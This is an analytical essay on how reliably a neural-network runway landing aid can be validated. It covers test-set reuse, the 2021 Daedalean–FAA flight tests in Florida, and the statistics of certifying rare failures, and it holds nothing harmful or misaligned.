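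Even choosing the best network from a fixed list biases its held-out score. Suppose that 20 candidate networks are equally good, and each gets the runway badly wrong in 10% of frames. The developers test them on 2,000 held-out frames and keep the one with the fewest errors. If the frames were independent, the winner's measured error rate would be about 8.7%, purely by luck. If errors persist for 18 frames at a time, the set is equivalent to only about 110 independent frames, and the winner's measured rate would be about 4.7%. Both figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent of each other. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

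### How far a held-out set can be reused

Statistical theory gives a simple answer if the developers choose all their candidates in advance. Let T be the number of models and n the number of independent test examples, with the loss on each example between 0 and 1. The measured average losses of all T models are then within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

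*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) includes a formula for the number of test examples needed. Measuring one model to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 examples, and measuring a hundred models on the same test set takes about 41,500. Collecting a new test set for each of the hundred models would take more than four million examples.

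The formula no longer applies once developers use the last score to choose the next model. The next model then depends on the held-out images, so they are no longer new data for it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this practice adaptive analysis.

The harm is limited by how much the developers learn from each result. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the feedback fits into k bits, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, because the developers could have received at most 2ᵏ different sets of feedback. Ten pass-or-fail answers therefore multiply the probability by no more than 1,024. A full table of errors after each experiment contains far more information.

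The Thresholdout procedure also limits feedback, by letting developers use the held-out data only through a program. The program compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with a little random noise added. Developers can make a very large number of queries, as long as not too many of them expose overfitting. However, the proof of this assumes that the examples are independent. Frames from the same approach are not, so a held-out set of 2,000 frames from a few approaches is effectively much smaller and would support far fewer queries.

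Developers on the 2021 project tracked the median error, the 95th-percentile error and the calibration of six outputs on six validation sets, or 108 numbers per evaluation. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that score models on several criteria, which users can weight as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. If the number of criteria is large enough relative to that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of models. For 10,000 models, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, and each is multiplied by some constant to give the required test set size.

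Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of models designed to exploit the feedback. They measured the gap between scores on the reused data and scores on fresh data. The 90th percentile of this gap averaged 8.4 percentage points when the attacker received feedback on several criteria and 4.1 points when the attacker received a single score. Honest developers don't design models to exploit feedback, and the paper doesn't establish how often ordinary work causes the same problem.

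Experiments on ordinary tuning are more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings and chose the best by either validation score or test score. Choosing by test score inflated the results on every benchmark, but often by less than the normal variation between random splits. The ranking of the models hardly changed. This may be because adjusting a few settings passes little information about the test set to the model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) outlines a related proposal to estimate overfitting by how much information is needed to describe a model to an expert who has seen none of the test results.

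Fregonara and colleagues also discuss earlier work that collected new test images for two well-known benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and by 11 to 14% on the other, mainly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, not because developers had overused the old test sets. Differences between images also seem to matter more than reuse in the landing data. Reusing the validation images probably inflated the scores somewhat, but median threshold error rose tenfold when the runway changed.

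Stable rankings help a team choose the better of two networks, but a certification applicant has to show that the chosen network's actual error is low enough. The benchmarks also contain thousands of separate examples, whereas results from a few landing approaches are much more affected by chance.

### Sealing the data and recording its history

Right after a data-collection flight, Daedalean's team can mark some recordings as test data. As a safeguard, the team leaves the test images unannotated, and nobody analyzes them until the final model is ready. Developers could still watch the video and learn which runways and weather to prepare for, so a stricter safeguard would also restrict access to the recordings.

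The company's storage system keeps each flight recording, annotation file, dataset and trained model permanently, and users cannot change or delete anything. For each item, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents do. Each new item also stores the hashes of the items it came from, so a reviewer can trace a trained network back through its dataset and annotations to the original flights. If the reviewer also looks up where each flight went, they can check whether the same approach or runway appears on both sides of a split. The system uses the MD5 hash function, which is good at detecting accidental damage but offers weaker protection against deliberate substitution, because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

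A separate team labels the data. The developers send it a list of landing sequences with written instructions, and it returns the labels as a batch. The developers then inspect a small random sample. They may accept or reject the whole batch, but they may not correct individual labels or ask for particular ones to be redone. This stops them from adjusting the labels to suit their network.

Separate annotators cannot prevent every labelling problem. If they consistently mark the threshold a little too far down the runway, the network will learn the same error, and its predictions will match the equally wrong validation labels. No way of splitting the images would reveal this, so Balduzzi and colleagues recommend comparing the labels with independent data such as satellite-navigation tracks.

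If a network fails on a held-out runway, the obvious remedy is to collect training data there. Once the network has trained on that data, the team can no longer use that runway to test how the system handles an unseen one, and has to fly to another runway for the next test.

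## The 2021 flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean flew its landing system along Florida's Atlantic coast with FAA observers on board. Seven of the approaches were to an airport that was not in the training data. The project never annotated a test set, so these approaches were its closest equivalent to a test of the whole system on unseen runways.

### Aircraft, observers and runways

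Avidyne, an avionics company that was developing products with Daedalean, provided the aircraft, a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a reprint of Daedalean's press release. An Avidyne pilot flew it, and two FAA members, David Sizoo and Ross Schaller, came along to watch. The onboard computer sent its guidance to a tablet in the cabin and to Avidyne's cockpit display.

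Daedalean asked the FAA members to watch whether the outline on the screen matched the runway, how far out the system found it, and whether the outline jittered or disappeared. It also asked them to compare the guidance with Avidyne's display. Balduzzi and colleagues give no pass mark for any of these checks, though they expected guidance to run from about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) before the threshold to 0.3 nautical miles (0.56 km).

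| Runway | Length × width | Training approaches | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4 |
| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | 2 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | 0 | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | 0 | 3 |

A runway's number is its compass heading in tens of degrees, so an aircraft landing on runway 12 flies roughly south-east. L and R mark the left and right runways of a parallel pair, so the two unseen runways are neighbouring strips at a single airport. Vero Beach was a new airport for the tests, but it lies in the same flat coastal area where the team had already recorded more than 40 training approaches with similar equipment. The flights therefore did not test a new region or a new camera.

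### Counting the approaches

Balduzzi and colleagues report 18 approaches in their summary, but their flight-test chapter describes 20, with nine on the first flight and eleven on the second. The summary evidently leaves out the landing at Melbourne that ended each flight. One of those landings was a success and the other a failure, so omitting them doesn't make the system look better.

The appendix also lists 20 approaches, but puts eleven on the first flight and nine on the second. It probably swaps the two flights, because its nine-approach flight has brief losses of lock on approaches 2 and 4 and bad tracks on approaches 6 and 8, the same approaches where the chapter reports trouble on the first flight. The runway names in the appendix don't fully fit either version. The table below follows the chapter, whose numbering agrees with its photographs of glare and low light. A dash means the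 chapter gives no detail.

| Flight and approaches | Runway and status | Glide slope | Manoeuvre | Light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 1 | Sebastian 10, familiar | 4° | Normal | Clear, midday | Guidance from 1.9 nautical miles |
| First: 2 and 4 | Sebastian 10, familiar | – | Hard turns | Clear, midday | Lock lost for a few seconds |
| First: 3 | Sebastian 10, familiar | – | – | Clear, midday | Guidance worked |
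| First: 5 and 7 | Vero Beach 12L, unseen | – | – | Clear, early afternoon | Guidance worked |
| First: 6 and 8 | Vero Beach 12L, unseen | – | – | Clear, early afternoon | No track on the target runway |
| First: 9 | Melbourne 9L, familiar | 8° | Steep descent | Clear, early afternoon | Guidance worked |
| Second: 1 | Vero Beach 12R, unseen | – | – | Before sunset | Angle good, distance and height too low |
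| Second: 2 | Vero Beach 12R, unseen | – | Hard turns | Before sunset | Guidance worked |
| Second: 3 | Vero Beach 12R, unseen | – | – | Before sunset | Guidance worked |
| Second: 4 to 10 | Sebastian 23, familiar | – | – | Glare, then dusk | Guidance late, from 1.4 nautical miles down to just over 1 |
| Second: 11 | Melbourne 9L, familiar | – | – | After sunset | System did not engage |

Seven of the 18 approaches in the summary have no reported tracking problem. Two had an interrupted lock, two never tracked the correct runway, and seven got guidance late. The summary's conclusion that "the system performed well" is generous, although several of the approaches with late guidance took place in light the system wasn't designed for.

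### Steep descents and hard turns

The team flew slopes from three to eight degrees, but the chapter gives a figure for only two approaches. The system handled eight degrees, the upper limit of its operating domain, once, in clear daylight on a familiar runway twice as wide as those at Sebastian. The shallowest test was half a degree above the lower limit of 2.5 degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues also mention tests near the limit of lateral deviation but don't give separate results for them.

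On three approaches, the pilot made sharp, deliberate deviations from the path. The system lost the runway on two of these approaches and found it again after a few seconds. The onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or about once every eight camera frames. Between detections, the software estimated how far the image had rotated and moved the runway's expected position to match.

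A rough calculation shows why this is fragile. In a turn of three degrees a second, the view swings by 4.2 degrees between detections. A runway 23 metres wide spans only about 0.7 degrees from one nautical mile away, and the crop for the second network has a margin of only one box width on each side. If the software misjudges the swing by a sixth, part of the runway falls outside the crop.

Balduzzi and colleagues expected faster hardware to make these interruptions highly unlikely. That is plausible and easy to check, because the team recorded every image and could replay the approaches on a faster computer.

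### The parallel runway and the river

Runway 12L at Vero Beach is about half as long as the parallel runway, 12R. On two of the four approaches to 12L, 12R came into view first and the system never settled on 12L. The other two approaches succeeded, as did all three to 12R, so the system succeeded on five of seven approaches to unseen runways. Three of those five were to 12R, which was probably easier to find because it is larger.

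These two failures provide little evidence about whether the network can recognise an unseen runway, because it recognised more than one and the software failed to select the right one. A familiar pair of parallel runways might have caused the same problem. Under the system's stated limits, the pilot or another system also has to choose between parallel runways. But the test version already used GPS to help with the initial selection, and it still failed half the time. Daedalean planned for a production version to show all the runways it detected and ask the pilot to confirm one.

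It is unclear what guidance the pilot received on those two approaches. According to the flight-test chapter, the system's uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance. According to the appendix, it formed a track outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The difference matters because the project's hazard analysis classifies a loss of guidance as minor for an advisory system, but wrong guidance with no warning as major. Balduzzi and colleagues mention extra monitoring in the test software, which would support the chapter, but elsewhere they write that the monitors for detecting a loss of function did not exist yet. It would be unwise to count these as safe failures until someone checks the recordings.

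The team had also switched off out-of-distribution detection, which is meant to reject images unlike the training data, because it was unfinished. According to the appendix, the later system easily recognises the bad tracks and withholds guidance. That would help if the system had locked on to something other than a runway, but much less if it had locked on to 12R, which is a real runway and therefore an ordinary input.

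The river with two bridges was a better case for such a check. The system briefly tracked it as a runway on the first flight, while the aircraft was between airports. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in these flights mainly to a lack of data and to a confidence threshold they set to avoid missing real runways. No tally of approaches includes the river, because the aircraft wasn't on approach at the time. The project's own measure of false tracks per flight hour covers only the landing phase, so it would exclude the river too.

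### Glare and dusk

The second flight took off at 18:06 and lasted an hour and 45 minutes. The sun's elevation fell below five degrees at about 19:13, and the sun set at about 19:39. Nearly 40 minutes of the flight were therefore outside the operating domain, and the last landing was roughly ten minutes after sunset.

The unseen runway, Vero Beach 12R, probably had easier light than Sebastian 23. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system did well at 12R despite challenging conditions, and that the first few approaches of the evening had the sun in view. But an aircraft landing on 12R flies south-east, with the setting sun behind it. Their photograph of severe glare comes from the fourth approach, the first to Sebastian 23, where the aircraft flew south-west.

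At Sebastian 23, guidance began about 1.4 nautical miles out on the first approach and closer to the runway as the light faded, but always more than one nautical mile out. It therefore covered between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the intended stretch. If the eleven approaches were spread evenly over the flight, the first one at Sebastian took place at about 18:45, when the sun was still well above the operating domain's five-degree limit, so darkness can't explain why guidance missed part of the stretch on that approach.

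The slow computer may have made the evening results worse. If the tracker needs n detections in a row before it offers a runway for selection, and the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the average wait in frames is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with n = 5 and a miss rate of p = 5%, which results in a wait of 5.84 frames. That takes just under a second on a computer that processes six frames a second, but about eight seconds on one that processes a frame every 1.4 seconds. If poor light raises the miss rate to 30%, the wait grows to 16.5 frames. The faster computer would need less than three seconds, while the slower one would need 23, in which an aircraft at 65 knots covers 0.4 nautical miles. The hardware could therefore have caused some of the delay at dusk, but the flights can't establish how much.

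The chapter describes these approaches favourably. It describes the guidance as still useful on the last approach at Sebastian, when the runway was barely visible. But it also includes a remark by the FAA pilots that the system did not detect the runway in the evening conditions, although they could see it.

The chapter doesn't tie the remark to any approach. It fits the final landing at Melbourne, where the system never engaged. It could also describe the late starts at Sebastian, if the pilots saw the runway well before the system detected it. A third possibility is approach 9 of the eleven-approach flight, where the appendix reports that the system failed to find the target runway with several runways in sight. If the appendix does swap the flights, this happened at Sebastian in the evening. The chapter doesn't mention such a failure, which would contradict the claim that guidance always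 began more than a nautical mile out.

Both descriptions of the light can be true. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what people in the cockpit saw. "Barely visible" may accurately describe the camera image but not the view through the windscreen. In that case, a better camera might help more than a better network. But for a pilot using the system as an aid, the comparison with their own eyes matters most.

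### What the GPS reference could confirm

To measure errors in the guidance, the team compared it with the aircraft's GPS position, which they assumed to be accurate to 10 metres. They measured vertical deviation as an angle from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold. At a distance of d metres before the threshold, a 10-metre error in height therefore corresponds to an angle of about

arctan(10 / (d + 1000)).

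This comes to 0.12 degrees at 2 nautical miles and 0.37 degrees at 0.3 nautical miles. Lateral deviation is measured from a point 2,000 metres beyond the threshold, so the same sideways error is 0.10 degrees at 2 nautical miles and 0.22 degrees at 0.3 nautical miles.

On the first approach to Sebastian, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The GPS track is accurate enough to support that figure at long range. Within about half a nautical mile of the threshold, a 10-metre error in GPS height amounts to more than 0.3 degrees, so the guidance could agree with the GPS while its true error was twice that. On a three-degree path, the aircraft is only about 30 metres up at 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, and 10 metres is a third of its height.

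The distant reference point makes errors near the runway look smaller. A 10-metre error at 0.3 nautical miles would be about one degree if measured from the threshold.

Near the ground, the GPS heights may have been more accurate than the assumed figure, because the team later corrected the track using the altitude at touchdown. This correction removes a constant height error but not a sideways error or a slow drift. GPS errors also tend to persist for minutes, so averaging over the hundreds of frames in an approach wouldn't remove them. A receiver that uses corrections from a nearby ground station can be accurate to a few centimetres, which would have resolved this uncertainty.

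GPS was more useful for checking distance. On the first approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system placed the aircraft slightly too close and too low because the database had the wrong runway width. An error of 9 centimetres in the width of a 32-metre runway shifts the distance estimate by 10 metres at 2 nautical miles. The glide slope angle stayed within 0.3 degrees.

The appendix reports the same kind of error on two other approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues introduce their safety analysis by describing the failures seen in flight as minor, but they then use the width error as an example of wrong guidance without warning, which their table rates as major. The error was small in this case, but a larger mistake in the database would have passed through the system in the same way, with nothing in the image to reveal it.

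### How far the campaign isolates a cause

The four runways with a clear role in the comparison had between zero and 25 training approaches, but the flights do not clearly show how much local data helps because the lighting also varied. The team flew Sebastian 10, which had 25 training approaches, at midday and Sebastian 23, which had two, at dusk. If the system did worse at Sebastian 23, the cause could be the light, the shortage of training data or both. Only Melbourne 9L appears in both flights. The system worked there in the afternoon and failed after sunset, which suggests that the light was the cause. Flying the same runways in the same order at midday and in the evening would have separated the two causes without adding many approaches.

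The flights also can't be used to check the validation results, because Daedalean was still changing the software. The version in the aircraft differed both from the one that Balduzzi and colleagues describe and from any future product. In validation, the median threshold error was 17.3 pixels on excluded runways, and the guidance at Vero Beach looks better than that figure would suggest. The aircraft may have carried a better-trained network, the filter may have smoothed out much of the error, or Vero Beach may resemble the Florida airports in the training data.

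Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the failure cases were "well understood". They reasonably attribute most of them to a slow computer, a parallel runway, a wrong width or too little light. None of these explanations had been tested in a second campaign, and 20 approaches are far too few to establish a failure rate near the certification targets.

Daedalean's publicity was more selective than the technical account. The company released a video of eight of the landings, each labelled as on a trained or untrained runway, according to Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021). In the press release that AVweb carried, the company's founder, Luuk van Dijk, highlighted an untrained runway that the system had spotted from "almost 5 km (3 NM)". The two figures don't match, since three nautical miles is 5.6 km. Either distance is a best case, well beyond those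 at which guidance began at Sebastian, and the release doesn't mention the failures.

### The system and its developer since 2021

The first Daedalean technology to go forward for certification was the neural network in PilotEye, which spots other aircraft. Avidyne applied for FAA approval of PilotEye in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Daedalean kept landing guidance, along with navigation and positioning, in an evaluation kit for helicopters.

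In later flights, Daedalean and the aerospace company Moog tested landing guidance, traffic detection and navigation without GPS on a Bell OH-58 helicopter, according to AIN (2025). When nobody can choose a landing site in advance, the system looks for a suitable one itself. In Florida, the system had to measure its position relative to a marked runway of known width, which is a different problem, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

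Destinus (2025) announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million, and completed the purchase by early January 2026. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* describes Destinus as a missile and drone developer. Civil work on pilot assistance and autonomy is to continue, according to Aerospace Testing International, but Destinus also wants to use the technology for navigation without satellites and in the seekers of interceptors and cruise missiles. Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, now oversees Destinus's military programmes.

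## What error rates a small number of approaches can establish

Even if all 18 approaches in the summary of the Florida tests had gone perfectly, a 10% failure rate would have remained quite possible, because a system that fails on one approach in ten would produce such a record 15% of the time. A few approaches can expose a bad system, but it takes a great many to show that a system is good enough to certify. The number depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out and on how much the approaches have in common.

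### A perfect record

Let p be the probability that the system fails on an approach. If p is the same every time and the approaches are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises. Testers usually reject any value of p that would make the observed record less likely than some small α, commonly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives the highest failure rate that survives:

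p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 5%, this is the upper 95% confidence limit. For 18 clean approaches it is 15%, and for 20 it is 14%.

The limit is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this the rule of three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. For 18 approaches it gives 17%, already near the exact answer. Ruling out a failure rate of p therefore takes about 3/p approaches without a failure. The last column of the table assumes one approach every nine minutes, the pace of Daedalean's data-collection flights in Florida.

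| Failure rate to rule out, per approach | Clean approaches needed | Flying time for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 45 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years without a break |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 510 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 51,000 years |

A well-funded test programme could verify Durand and colleagues' target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, but not their target of one wrong latitude in ten million.

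These numbers apply only if there are no failures. A single failure raises the required number of approaches by 58%, and two failures more than double it. After a failure, the developers would usually correct the fault and start counting again, because the earlier approaches tested a different system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. This rule is hard to meet with neural networks, because retraining can change the response to every image, including images from approaches that the old version handled well.

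### Two failures in seven

On the seven approaches to unseen runways, the system succeeded five times and failed twice. The tester now needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The exact 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which two or more failures in seven would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, so p = 3.7%.

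Its upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer failures would have that probability:

(1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p = 71%.

The true rate could therefore be one failure in 25 approaches or two in three.

The flights can't even show that unseen runways were harder than familiar ones. According to the flight-test chapter, two of the seven approaches to unseen runways and one of the 13 to familiar runways ended without usable guidance. If three failures fell at random among the 20 approaches, at least two would land in the group of seven 27% of the time. The much larger gap in the validation errors is better evidence that unseen runways are harder.

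The interval from 4% to 71% is also too narrow to describe unseen runways in general. It is valid only if the seven approaches were independent samples of all the approaches the system might make to new runways, but all seven were to two neighbouring runways at Vero Beach, and both failures involved the same parallel runway. If the team had flown 700 approaches there and the system had failed on 200, the interval would have shrunk to about 25% to 32%. That would have described Vero Beach accurately, but it would not have shown how many other airports have a second runway that comes into view first, or some other feature that causes the system to fail.

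Vero Beach is a sample of one for estimating the share of new airports where the system works. Even if every approach there had succeeded, the formula with n = 1 would give an upper limit of 95% for the share of airports where the system fails. The table extends the calculation to more airports. It assumes that the tester picks them at random from all those the system is meant to serve and decides beforehand what counts as a pass, such as correct guidance on five approaches out of five.

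| Airports tested, all passed | Upper 95% limit on the share of airports where the system would fail the test | Chance of missing a problem that affects one airport in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Choosing airports at random matters as much as how many are tested. Test teams prefer airports near their base, and those tend to share terrain, climate and building styles. A system could pass at twenty airports along one coast and still fail at most airports in the mountains. Daedalean chose Vero Beach because it was convenient, so it was not strictly a random sample, even of one airport.

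### Approaches that resemble each other

Most test campaigns will fall somewhere between one airport and a new airport for every approach. Statisticians handle such clustered data with a correction called the design effect. Suppose that a team flies m approaches at each airport, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two approaches to the same airport. If each result has variance s², the average of the m results has variance

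(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of approaches by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent approaches that would provide as much information. The effective sample size equals the total number of approaches when ρ is zero. When ρ is one, all the approaches at an airport have the same result, so together they count as a single approach.

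The next table shows how much 100 approaches are worth when a team divides them in different ways.

| Division of 100 approaches | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.2 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 airports, one approach each | 100 | 100 |
| 20 airports, five each | 56 | 33 |
| 5 airports, 20 each | 21 | 10 |
| 1 airport, 100 approaches | 5 | 2 |

More flying barely improves the last row. As m grows, the effective sample size for a single airport levels off at 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, any number of approaches there provides no more information than five independent approaches would.

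Estimating ρ for a given system requires data from at least two airports, to measure how much results differ between them. Data from Vero Beach alone therefore can't provide an estimate. If ρ were 0.5, the seven approaches there would provide less information than two independent approaches.

Flying each approach at a different airport gives the most information per approach, but not necessarily per dollar, because another circuit of the same airfield costs much less than a flight to a new one. Repeated approaches at one airport are also the only way to separate the effect of the airport from the effects of light, slope and weather. A sensible plan would be to visit many airports and fly a handful of approaches at each. Clustering affects conformal prediction as well as failure counts. Conformal prediction attaches guaranteed error margins to a network's outputs, but it loses its usual guarantee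 if the calibration images come in clusters.

### A bound from a million images

Counting frames instead of approaches makes the sample look much larger. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how precisely a test on a million images would estimate the average error of their second network, which outlines the runway. They divided each error by the standard deviation the network estimates for that output to get a normalised error. A normalised error of 2 is twice the network's estimate of its typical error.

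If the normalised errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the measured average of n of them lies within

√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues set n to 10⁶ and assumed that σ was below 5. They wanted the mean and the variance of all six outputs to be right together with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁷, so they divided the allowance by twelve and used δ = 10⁻⁷/12. The factor √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is then 5.76, and the bound is

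5.76 × 5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.029.

The test would therefore fix the average normalised error to within about 3% of a reported standard deviation.

The 10⁻⁷ in this calculation is the chance of drawing a misleading test set. It does not measure how often the aircraft receives wrong guidance, although it happens to equal the hourly limit for hazardous failures. The bound also applies to averages, and the average error can be tiny even when one frame in a thousand is badly wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate the frequency of large errors from the mean and variance by assuming that errors are normally distributed. Their own plots depart from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are.

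The million images were hypothetical. For the example, the researchers assumed, "optimistically" in their words, that such a test set would reproduce the values from the validation data. The six validation sets contained only about 10,000 real images, for which the same formula gives 0.29. Collecting a million would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, or about 1,850 approaches, and 20 professional annotators would need roughly six weeks to label them. A camera taking 30 frames a second would collect a million images in nine hours, but the researchers point out that these would be less varied. The formula gives 0.029 in both cases because it uses only the number of frames and assumes they are independent.

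Correcting it for the persistence of errors is straightforward. The variance of an average grows by a factor called the integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly the number of frames that must pass before an error counts as fresh. The second network's errors persisted for about three seconds, or 18 frames, so a million frames are worth about 56,000 independent ones, and the bound becomes

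0.029 × √18 ≈ 0.12.

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 90 frames in three seconds, and the bound is 0.27. It would collect the million images in a fifth of the time the slower camera would take, but the bound would be more than twice as wide.

This correction alone does little to weaken the result, because the assumed σ of 5 is well above the standard deviations in the validation data, which were between 0.51 and 0.73. With σ = 1, the corrected bound would be 0.024, tighter than the original figure.

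Errors that last longer than a few seconds are more serious, and the three-second figure leaves out many of them. The calculation subtracts each approach's average error before measuring how long errors persist, so an error that stays constant throughout an approach disappears from the result. The figure also comes from approaches in the training set. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example from a validation approach to Buochs, the errors in one output persisted for six seconds.

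They had direct evidence of such constant errors. They left one runway out of the validation data for this calculation because the network's errors there were markedly biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the glide slope estimates up or down in a later simulation that used the same error figures. They disclose the exclusion, and it is defensible in a worked example of the method. But the bound therefore covers only runways on which the network has no such bias, and nobody can tell in advance which unseen runways those are.

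The effect is easy to estimate by treating the average error on each runway as one observation. Suppose that these averages vary from runway to runway with a standard deviation of 1, in the same normalised units. With 14 runways, the formula gives

5.76 × 1 / √14 ≈ 1.5,

about 50 times the published figure. Getting back down to 0.029 would take some 40,000 runways, however many frames the camera took on each. Few people would insist on a one-in-ten-million chance of a misleading sample, and at ordinary 95% confidence the 14 runways would give 0.5. Even then, the true average error on new runways could differ from the measured one by half a reported standard deviation.

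### Misses that come in runs

Assuming that frames are independent does far more harm to estimates of how often the system loses the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues make this assumption when they calculate a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of losing lock within five minutes, or 1,800 frames, if the detector misses one frame in ten and the tracker loses lock after ten misses in a row. They write that a complete assessment would include correlations.

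A simple way to include them is to let q be the probability that a miss follows a miss, while keeping the overall miss rate at 10%. A run of misses then ends, on average, on 0.1 × (1 − q) of all frames. Runs begin as often as they end, and a run that has begun reaches ten frames with probability q⁹. The expected number of lost locks in five minutes is therefore about

1,800 × 0.1 × (1 − q) × q⁹.

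| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Expected lost locks in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 1.1 frames | 0.00000016 |
| 30% | 1.4 frames | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.18 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 4.8 |

Detectors with the same frame-by-frame score could thus lose the runway anywhere from almost never to about once a minute. The last row is not an extreme case. A run of five frames lasts less than a second, and the misses in that row have an integrated autocorrelation time of about 1.3 seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues measured more than twice that for the errors of the second network, but they report no figure for the detector.

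Designers can make the tracker wait longer before it gives up, but correlated misses make the necessary wait much longer. At q = 80%, the tracker would have to tolerate 87 misses in a row to bring the expected number back to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That takes 14.5 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 65 knots covers almost 500 metres while relying on an extrapolated position.

Measuring q requires no extra flights, because the recordings already contain every miss in order. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes q, the chance of a failure when the previous run of the software failed, in its reliability assessment. The method uses the total number of failures and the number that came directly after another failure. A landing project could report both numbers alongside its miss rate.

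### The case against proving reliability by testing

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that aviation demanded of ordinary software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

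They also rejected the common shortcut of correcting each fault as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the curve. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, one program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to find 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

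*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In the paper's example from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

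They then asked what a long run without failures is worth to someone with no other evidence. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, such a person should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t + t₀).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. By roughly the same reasoning, 18 clean approaches would give an even chance that the next 18 are also clean.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds its own risk. The targets are therefore not absurdly strict, as a regulator could claim they are.

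Aviation usually responds by requiring a disciplined development process. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini give a critical summary of the position of DO-178B, the predecessor of today's software guidance. They say it demands a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove that a system achieves it, accepts other evidence that is insufficient. They would prefer authorities to admit the uncertainty and, where necessary, decide openly what risk is acceptable and set a less strict target for a system's early years. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often attribute to them a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

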